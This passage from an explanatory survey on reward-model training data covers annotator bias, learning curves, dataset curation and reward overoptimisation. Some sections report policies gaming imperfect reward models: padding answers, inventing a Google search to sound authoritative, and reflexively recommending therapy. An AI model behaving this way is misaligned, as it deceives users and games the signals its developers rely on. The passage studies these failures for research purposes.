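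Even a genuine preference can do harm when amplified. Someone who prefers the list in 65% of comparisons doesn't necessarily want lists in 90% of answers. Developers may need to limit how much the policy favors a feature even when they decide the labels are correct.

### Bias in the labels and bias in the answers

A feature can also predict the labels when no annotator cares about it. Suppose a strong model and a weak one write the two answers in every pair. Annotators judge only content, and they choose the strong model's answer 70% of the time. The strong model uses lists in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 30%. When only one answer in a pair has a list, the strong model wrote that answer 78% of the time. The answer with the list therefore wins 61% of those comparisons, not far from the 65.5% in Skywork.

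New annotators would reproduce this pattern, because it comes from the choice of answer-writing models. Using pairs in which the same model wrote both answers would remove most of it, and pairs that differ only in formatting would expose it. The ranking of answer-writing models that Verhoeven and colleagues found in reward models' memory has the same origin. A bias in the labels themselves, however, persists no matter how carefully developers balance the answers. Factors outside the text can also influence votes. On the French site, users may trust a model more because it replies quickly, and a reward model that receives only the text could attribute those votes to the faster model's style.

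### Which remedy helps most

Recruiting a different pool helps only if the new people lack the bias. GPT-4 favours emojis and links, which human annotators mostly don't, so human labels would correct those two biases. Humans and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text and lists, though GPT-4 usually does so more strongly. The features that predict the preferred answer do differ between public datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that they included clear sections and educational content in Anthropic's dialogue data, and surprise and detail in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so this comparison doesn't show what changing the annotators alone would do. Shapira and colleagues suggest the cheaper change of having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers, because an author who holds a mistaken belief may favour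 the answer that confirms it. This is a conjecture they haven't tested.

The best evidence on the effect of instructions comes from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues report weaker format biases there than in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 made one overall choice. This holds for bold text, which was 2.5 times as common in preferred as in rejected answers in AlpacaEval but only 1.2 times as common in UltraFeedback. It doesn't hold for lists, where the ratio was 1.24 in both. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the effect of the instructions is uncertain even for bold text.

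The evidence is strongest for counterfactual pairs, because researchers compared the same reward models before and after using them. Their main weakness is that someone has to name the bias first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by naming the good qualities instead. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, since neither answer addresses it. These ties teach the reward model to ignore length and formatting, whereas Bharadwaj's pairs teach it to penalize them. Average RewardBench accuracy rose by up to 5.4%. However, the language model that lists the qualities may have its own biases, which the method would pass on to the reward model.

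Correcting one feature can also push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, though not format bias. It chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5% before the retraining.

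Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. They construct an example with four starting policies and one corrected reward model. The reward model's test results are the same whichever policy is used, but training leads to different outcomes because each policy ends up producing different answers. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough information to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward model and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy.

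The best remedy therefore depends on what people choose in controlled pairs. If they reject a feature that the reward model scores highly, as with jargon, a few hundred counterfactual pairs are the cheapest well-supported correction. If the annotators themselves favour the feature, counterfactual pairs replace their judgment with the developer's, so the developer needs evidence from outside the pool, such as expert review or actual users' choices, before deciding which answer to label as better.

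## How reward-model accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

A learning curve plots a reward model's performance on held-out comparisons against the number of comparisons it trained on. Researchers train copies of the same base model on, say, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 labels and test every copy on the same pairs. Extra labels average out noise and expose coincidental patterns, but they don't remove a bias that annotators share. The curve therefore shows only how closely the model matches the judgments behind the test labels.

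### Reading a learning curve

Plots of reward-model accuracy nearly always show the number of comparisons on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each step to the right doubles that number. A straight line means that every doubling adds the same number of points of accuracy. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons then improves accuracy as much as going from one million to two million, which takes a hundred times as many new labels.

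The line has to bend eventually, because disagreement among annotators puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the ceiling is 80% and a model trained on 10,000 comparisons scores 70%. Accuracy might rise in a straight line until it hits the ceiling, or each doubling might close a tenth of the remaining gap:

| Comparisons | One point per doubling | A tenth of the gap per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
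| 80,000 | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| 640,000 | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| 10 million | 80.0% | 76.5% |

At 80,000 comparisons the two differ by 0.3 points, which is well below the standard error of about 1.4 points for a test on 1,000 pairs. A curve that covers only a few doublings therefore can't show how much a tenfold or hundredfold increase in comparisons would raise accuracy.

The source of the test labels matters as much as the shape of the accuracy curve. In the earlier example of five annotators with strong feelings about answers that mention a doctor, the model's accuracy would rise towards 61% on their own labels but stay at 50% on new annotators' labels.

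### The early curves

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, or a little over three points across the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

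That model, trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, also did well on summaries of news articles, where it agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time and annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the improved version was also shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A model can therefore be close to human level on average and still be weak on pairs where a shortcut, such as favoring longer summaries, gives the wrong answer.

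Two years later, Anthropic fitted a formula to its own curves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for one pass at a fixed learning rate. Since no comparison came up twice, accuracy partway through a run indicates what a dataset of that size would give. On the helpfulness comparisons, the results roughly followed

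```
accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)
```

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual reading in machine learning, a doubling of the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.04 points. If the base is 10, a doubling adds only 0.45. The natural logarithm also puts the rate close to the 1.1 points from summarisation, although agreement between two different tasks is weak evidence about notation.

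If the formula's logarithms are natural, it predicts that a 52-billion-parameter model will reach about 68% accuracy after 8,000 comparisons, 71.5% after 80,000 and 75% after 800,000. Reaching 80% would take more than 20 million. The predictions for 800,000 comparisons and above are extrapolations, since the main dataset held only about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. The formula also cannot hold indefinitely, because with enough comparisons it would predict accuracy above 100%.

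The simple formula had already failed within the paper. Trends were less regular when the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. On the OpenAI summarisation data, accuracy changed abruptly between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. Bai and colleagues suggest that the abrupt change may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

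That jump may also explain why the two studies disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the model helped more than doubling the data, whereas in the Anthropic fit, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model. Stiennon and colleagues' models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which includes the sizes at which accuracy jumped, and this would raise the average gain from a larger model. These results therefore give no general answer to Bai and colleagues' question of whether to pay for more data or a larger model.

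Another reason to be careful with the Anthropic curve is that some of its gain in accuracy may have come from closer imitation of a few crowdworkers. When the company chose its regular crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers trained on 95% of the comparisons and tested on the other 5%, which would put the same prolific people in both sets. On about 320 test comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the reward models agreed with the crowdworkers more often. But the largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so it had learned more than the crowdworkers' peculiarities.

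In 2023, Meta extended the range to about 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models, and the accuracy of its reward models had not levelled off by the end. Its final helpfulness model scored only 63% on Meta's own helpfulness test but 72% on Anthropic's. Weak preferences among annotators explain much of the low score. When annotators had called one answer significantly better, the model picked the same answer 81% of the time, compared with 55% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Anthropic had discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences before training and testing. The slope of a learning curve can be compared across projects, with some caution, but its height mostly reflects how close in quality the two answers in a typical pair are.

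Measured accuracy can even fall as the policy's replies improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly. Good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. A developer who keeps testing on the newest policy's replies may therefore see accuracy stay flat while the reward model improves.

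### Fifteen million forum votes

Paid labels become expensive long before a learning curve covers many doublings of the number of comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) got much further by using votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They sampled two replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, counting acceptance by the asker as one more upvote. This gave about 15 million comparisons, which they used to train Qwen2.5 models, open language models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass over the data.

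A preference label based on upvotes is unusual because it pools the judgments of everyone who voted. Most replies had fewer than ten upvotes, so the pooling is modest, but one person's quirks still affect the label less than they would if a single annotator decided. The label still reflects habits shared across the forum.

The researchers tested the models on comparisons from other sources and measured the Bradley-Terry loss. The outcome depended on what made one answer better than the other:

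| Kind of test | Why one answer is better | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | The other has a planted error, goes off topic or is incomplete | Improves with data | Improves with data | Improves with data |
| Objective | It is correct, judged by a known solution or an automatic check | No improvement | Improves weakly on two of six tests, worsens on some harder ones | Improves throughout |
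| Subjective | People or GPT-4 preferred it | Soon levels off or worsens | Soon levels off or worsens | Soon levels off or worsens |

On the adversarial tests, loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by a similar proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models may favor polished but wrong answers because they were trained on too little data. More comparisons of mathematical or coding answers do little for a small model that can't identify the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse at some of the objective tests as its forum data grew.

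#### Why the subjective tests did not improve

The loss can rise without the model ranking answers any worse. Suppose it ranks 65% of the pairs correctly and always with a score gap of 1. Its average loss is then 0.66. If further training doubles every gap, it still ranks 65% correctly, but the loss climbs to 0.83 because the wrongly ranked pairs now have larger gaps. In a later analysis, the researchers removed this effect by rescaling the scores to fit each test set as well as possible, but more training data still brought no improvement on the subjective tests.

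Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the test labels are noisy, because people differ over what is useful and how much detail they want. Noise can hide part of an improvement but is unlikely to hide all of it. If a fifth of the test labels were random errors, a real ten-point gain would still appear as a six-point gain.

The other explanation is that the forum models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while both count in a response's favor in some of the test labels. To check this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the test labels from the model's score gap and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. After accounting for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on votes from Chatbot Arena, so style had been hiding some of the benefit of a larger model.

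Style doesn't explain why more data didn't help, though. The clearest evidence comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which trained annotators follow detailed guidelines and several people judge each answer. Controlling for style hardly changed the results there, so those labels are not very sensitive to it, yet the curve was as flat as the others. Wang and colleagues say the question is still open, but they suspect conflicts over other qualities that they didn't measure.

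That suspicion is plausible when the training and test labels come from different pools of people. Fifteen million votes give a precise estimate of what StackExchange users like, but once the model has learned the preferences they share with chatbot users, learning the rest more precisely doesn't help it predict what chatbot users like and may hurt. Results on two automatic benchmarks also fit this explanation. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 answers, its results on AlpacaEval, whose judge receives no instruction about length, peaked after 0.6 million training pairs. Its results on Arena Hard, whose judge is told to look for concise answers, kept improving until 10 million.

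#### What the extra data taught

The researchers also tracked the models' accuracy on held-out StackExchange comparisons, split by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Very early in training, a model ranked 82% of the comparisons correctly when voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. After that, accuracy stayed about level on the longer-reply comparisons, and nearly all the improvement came from the shorter-reply comparisons, where accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

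Stiennon and colleagues found the same weakness with shortened summaries, but here it diminishes. The models' choices also correlated more strongly with length than the voters' choices did, and this correlation declined with more data and larger models. So when a reward model exaggerates a mild preference for length in its labels, more comparisons from the same source can reduce the exaggeration, but not the preference itself.

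In the largest run, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this an epiphany, in which the model learned a more general representation of preferences. It occurred in a single run, so it may be an accident of the optimisation. But no smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would have predicted it, which is a reason not to extrapolate with confidence.

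### Fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons

The forum models were meant as a starting point for ordinary preference data. To test them in that role, the researchers fine-tuned the models on three datasets: about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, about 100,000 from UltraFeedback and about 800,000 from a public collection called RLHFlow. They did the same with the plain Qwen2.5 models. For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy after allowing for style was as follows, with the plain model's result before the arrow and the forum-trained model's after it:

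| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 | UltraFeedback, 100,000 | RLHFlow, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Correct answers in mathematics (PPE) | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Correct code (RM-Bench) | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
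| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

The gain from forum training shrinks as the second dataset grows. On code it falls from 8.5 points to 2.9 and then 1.3. (The paper reports relative changes, so it gives the first gain as 14.08%.) On mathematics and code, the forum-trained model with 7,000 comparisons comes within about three points of the plain model with 800,000. On Chatbot Arena votes the gain is under two points at every size, in line with the flat curves on subjective tests.

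The plain model's results also show that a larger dataset doesn't always produce a more accurate reward model. Replacing HelpSteer2 with a dataset 14 times as large raised agreement with Chatbot Arena votes by 0.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on those votes when trained on HelpSteer2 than on UltraFeedback. It also scored 2.5 points higher on a test of correct code and almost four points higher on a set of deliberately misleading answers in RewardBench. Training on UltraFeedback gave better results on helpfulness in RMB and on reasoning. The largest dataset produced the worst results on harmlessness, by about nine points. These datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labellers as well as in size, so one can't read the table's columns as points on a learning curve.

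Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective judgments depends less on adding forum data than on finding better ways to collect and model preferences. They also consider it crucial to reduce the influence of a small number of people's views. Their experiments support the first claim but did not vary the number of annotators, so the second depends on other evidence.

### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

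The most direct test of quantity against quality is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after curation, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

#### The curation loop

Curation begins with 80,000 seed pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, a language model describes the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what the user would want from an answer, then writes a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators verify some of the pairs. They can search the web, run code and consult other language models, but they must make the final judgment themselves. The researchers use these verified pairs, called the gold set, for validation. For training, they use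 the silver set, which consists of other pairs labeled by language models.

Each round of the loop has three steps. The first is to train a reward model on the silver set and keep the version that does best on the gold set.

The second step looks for the reward model's weak spots. For every gold pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the human label. The system then fetches k similar pairs from the pool that nobody has checked yet:

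```
k = 8                          if p is 0.5 or less
k = 8 × (1 - p), rounded up    if p is more than 0.5
```

Each gold pair that the reward model ranks incorrectly adds eight new pairs. A pair that it ranks correctly with p = 0.6 adds four, and one that it ranks correctly with p = 0.95 adds one.

In the third step, several language models label the new pairs. Each prompt includes similar pairs from the gold set with their human labels, so the models can imitate the annotators. Each model labels every pair several times, and the researchers combine the labels, first within each model and then across models. They add the combined labels to the silver set and newly verified human labels to the gold set, then begin the next round. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

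The remaining tens of millions of pairs go through a second stage without human help. If the best reward model from the rounds scores the answer marked as chosen in the public dataset higher, the pair passes unchanged. If not, the language models judge it again, with gold examples in the prompt. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used its agreement with the original labels as a further filter.

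#### What curation changed

Liu and colleagues compared curated and uncurated data on an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve the reward model over one trained on the seed data alone. With curated pairs, scores rose throughout, and rose most in the second stage, which added the most pairs. In the final training run on this version, an 8-billion-parameter model passed the average score of the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, with only 1.8% of the data, about 290,000 pairs.

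The researchers assigned all the pairs with original human labels to the first stage. If they divided the early version in the same way, the 12 million uncurated pairs had only automatic labels. In that case, the result shows the effect of adding more machine judgments of uneven quality, and is little evidence about whether 12 million careful human labels would help.

Smaller experiments on the first round tested which part of curation matters. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Filtering by human annotators improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

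What the annotators had in front of them mattered even more than their presence:

| Human curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (seed data only) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| They also see the description and guideline for the pair | 72.1 |
| They also follow the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before any curation. The 0.4-point gain from ordinary annotation could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large for that. Most preference datasets consist of ordinary annotation like that in this experiment, which suggests that much of their error comes from judgments the same annotators would correct if they had the means to check them.

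#### Whose judgment the filter spreads

Curation makes the labels more consistent with the gold set, so it also spreads any biases in the gold set. If the annotators who verified the gold pairs all favour thorough answers, that preference appears in the examples given to the language models, and the reward models learn it. The filters then select for it among millions of pairs that no annotator read, so the preferences of a few people could shape a huge dataset.

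A minority's sincere labels are also at risk. Suppose 30% of users prefer a blunt answer and the reward model has learned the majority's view. A public pair with the majority label passes unchanged, while a pair with the minority label goes back to judges who have been shown how the gold annotators choose. For an experimental version of the model, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of pairs from the discarded 14 million and trained on them, which raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain shows that many of the discarded labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards, but not how many were reasonable dissent. Liu and colleagues say that they didn't investigate the reversed pairs further and that not all discarded pairs are wrong or useless.

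Their survey of 31 earlier open reward models gives a reason not to rely on a single benchmark. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. A learning curve based on RewardBench alone could have risen for a year without much general progress.

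### Counting information instead of comparisons

Published preference datasets range from thousands to tens of millions of comparisons, and larger ones don't always produce better reward models. InternLM2-Reward was trained on 2.4 million private comparisons, and its 20-billion-parameter model averages 67.1 on the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. An 8-billion-parameter model from the first Skywork series, trained on 80,000 comparisons, averages 69.1. The base models also differ, but InternLM2-Reward's thirty times as much data didn't offset the other differences.

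Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison before they settled on StackExchange. They took 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set:

| Source of the 800,000 pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | RMB | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

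The source of the pairs makes a difference of up to 17 points, even when the number of pairs, the base model and the type of label are the same. At one point per doubling, closing that gap with more data would take over 100,000 times as many pairs. Surprisingly, the last row shows that a model trained only on questions about mathematics judged chatbot answers nearly as well as one trained on the full range of topics. A narrow range of subjects seems to be less of a handicap than poor labels, at least on these tests.

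#### Noise

Random errors reduce the information in each label by an amount that one can calculate. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the link between a feature and the labels weakens by a factor of 1 − 2e. For closely matched answers, the information about the feature's weight falls by the square of that factor:

| Labels flipped at random | Clean labels worth as much as 1 million |
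|---|---|
| 10% | 640,000 |
| 20% | 360,000 |
| 30% | 160,000 |
| 40% | 40,000 |

By this estimate, 800,000 clean comparisons are as useful as five million with 30% errors. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. Models trained on the filtered Quora data then did better on every benchmark, while those trained on the filtered StackExchange data improved noticeably only on objective tests. More errors in the Quora votes would explain the difference.

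By the same calculation, Skywork's 12 million uncurated pairs would have been equivalent to 480,000 clean ones, six times the seed data, even if 40% of their labels had been random errors. The reward model should therefore have improved. It didn't, so random noise is probably not the main problem. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't fix the likelier problems, which are that many pairs repeat what is already in the seed data, or that their errors lean the same way, as they would if the language models that labelled them shared a bias.

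#### What a pair can teach

A correct label can still carry very little information. The earlier figure of 1/4 of a unit per label applies when the answers are evenly matched and only one has the feature. In general, a label carries p(1 − p)x² units of information, where p is the probability of the choice and x is how much the two answers differ in the feature. If they differ by 0.3 units instead of 1, the label carries 9% as much information. If the choice is so obvious that p is 98%, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.02, and the label carries 8% as much information as one for an evenly matched pair with the same difference in the feature. The most informative pairs differ clearly in some respect, but people could reasonably choose either answer.

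The filters in the second stage of Skywork's curation most easily pass pairs that the reward model already ranks the same way as the label, and many of those will be obvious. The filters therefore remove errors but also keep many pairs that teach the model little. The first stage has the opposite effect, because it fetches pairs that resemble the model's mistakes.

Comparisons also overlap, as they did when InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers to one prompt. A typical conversation in the Anthropic data contains about four comparisons, so 96,000 comparisons come from roughly 24,000 conversations. The number of conversations is more relevant for learning what people want across many topics.

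#### Judging single pairs by their influence

One can also measure the contribution of individual pairs in a dataset. A pair's influence is how much the loss on a set of held-out comparisons would change if the pair were left out of training. Retraining the model once per pair would take far too much computation, so influence functions approximate this change from gradients, the directions in which each comparison pushes the model's weights. A training pair helps if it pushes the weights in the same direction as the held-out comparisons do, and harms if it pushes them the other way.

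If a reward model has not yet learned to favor long or short answers, training it on a pair that differs only in length, where the annotator chose the longer answer, raises its weight on length. This lowers the loss on held-out pairs where the annotator chose the longer answer and raises it on those where the annotator chose the shorter one. If most of the held-out annotators prefer short answers, the training pair gets a bad score, even though its annotator may have read both answers carefully and chosen the one she preferred.

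Like Skywork's filters, an influence score therefore can't distinguish a mistake from a difference in taste. It measures how useful a pair is for predicting one particular group's preferences. A developer who deletes pairs with bad scores brings the training data closer to the held-out annotators' preferences. If those annotators belong to the same small team that labeled the training data, deleting those pairs will preserve the team's quirks.

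## How much optimisation a given amount of data supports

Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well a reward model scores answers that already exist. Developers then use the model to search for answers that score higher than almost anything in the training set, and even a model that passed the accuracy test can score those answers wrongly. Developers need stable alignment, which means behaviour that changes little when they draw a new sample of data, change the random seed or optimise harder.

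Redrawing the data means collecting comparisons from other annotators on other prompts. If a policy trained with the new data behaves differently, the old one had learned something particular to the original annotators or prompts. A new random seed keeps the same comparisons but changes their order and the starting weights of the reward model's last layer. If the policy then behaves differently, the comparisons didn't fully determine its behaviour. Optimising harder means choosing from more answers or training the policy for longer, and a policy fails this check if overoptimisation sets in.

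A policy can pass some of these checks and fail another. If a whole annotator pool slightly favours longer answers, retraining with new seeds or new annotators from that pool produces much the same policy, but the policy's answers get longer as the developer optimises harder.

### Why accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough

Suppose one answer in a thousand falsely claims to have looked something up, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. A test on 1,000 pairs contains about two of them, so the flaw costs at most about 0.2 points of accuracy. Best-of-N selection finds it quickly:

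| Answers to choose from (N) | Chance that the system returns a false claim |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 512 | 40% |
| 4,096 | 98% |

Bai and colleagues found a similar flaw in Anthropic's reward models. In one test item, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know. In the other, it claims to have run a Google search and gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers but had trained the reward models only on text from language models, so the training data probably contained few answers like these.

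*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways that optimising an imperfect score goes wrong. The mildest comes from random error. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, the top-scoring answer usually has both high quality and an error in its favour. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. The policy therefore keeps improving as its score rises, but only half as much.

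True quality usually falls only when the link between score and quality changes outside the training data. For example, a policy may pad its answers until extra length no longer improves them but still raises their score.

Many of Anthropic's early policies went wrong in a similar way, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in the harmlessness data, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of good replies to difficult requests. The policies' harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the training data, where the reward model had little evidence.

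### Where the true reward peaks

A developer would need fresh human judgments at every level of optimisation to find where answers start getting worse. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models.

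The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new and the starting policy, the curves followed

```
best-of-N:               gold gain = d × (α - β × d)
reinforcement learning:  gold gain = d × (α - β × log d)
```

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence needed to reach it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, then found that it also held for N up to 60,000.

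Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. However, α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, so the study gave no formula relating them to the amount of data.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so the models trained on small datasets were limited by too little information rather than too few training steps. Larger reward models did not appear to need much less data than smaller ones to get past this minimum, but the researchers note that this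 contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up.

In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings. DPO and related methods, which leave out the reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports win rates for these methods, judged by GPT-4, in place of gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those win rates well, and correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation.

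### Checking a policy with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation without a gold model. They split about 140,000 human comparisons at random into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the policies' answers with the other.

The two reward models, each trained on half of the data, agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own answers during reinforcement learning. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher average scores than the other. The policy had earned the excess by exploiting errors specific to that model's half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

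This test splits the comparisons at random without separating the annotators. A few prolific crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's data, so most of their habits appear in both halves. If a policy exploits one of those habits, both reward models give it a high score and the gap between them stays at zero. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same way. The policies in this experiment could write at most 32 tokens per reply, which left them little room to gain reward by padding. The point at which the scores diverged is therefore specific to these conditions and may come earlier for a policy that writes full-length answers.

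Human judgments revealed a larger discrepancy. When crowdworkers compared versions of a later policy from different stages of training, their choices showed that it had improved, but much less than its reward-model scores predicted. This was partly because the crowdworkers' conversations didn't resemble the prompts on which the reward model had scored the policy. Rescoring the crowdworkers' conversations brought the prediction considerably closer to their choices, but it was still too high.

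### More prompts are not more preference data

Training the reward model requires preference comparisons, while training the policy requires only prompts. Extra prompts allow more optimisation against the same reward model, but they add no information about anyone's preferences.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained Zhipu AI's language models on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score rose steadily throughout, but performance on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. Sampling more answers per prompt also soon stopped helping much. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, four answers per prompt raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5, and sixteen raised it only to 53.6.

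Hou and colleagues trained reward models on sampled solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions and used them to pick the best of 4 or 64 answers. The models picked better answers when trained on more questions or more solutions per question. For the same total number of solutions, having more questions worked better. Five solutions to each of 11,000 questions beat forty solutions to each of about 1,400. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result is evidence about the variety of prompts but not about annotators' tastes.

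Reinforcement learning improved responses much less than best-of-N selection did with the same reward models. Part of the shortfall must therefore come from how reinforcement learning uses the scores, and better comparisons alone might not remove it. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat quality, policies trained against a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained against the 32-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the human preference labels.

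Stronger policies also gain less from a fixed reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy but 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with policies smaller than these, although their larger policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as their smaller one.

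Training the policy on extra prompts can even reduce its performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected prompts in policy training from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered overall performance. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy.

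### A limit set by the number of comparisons

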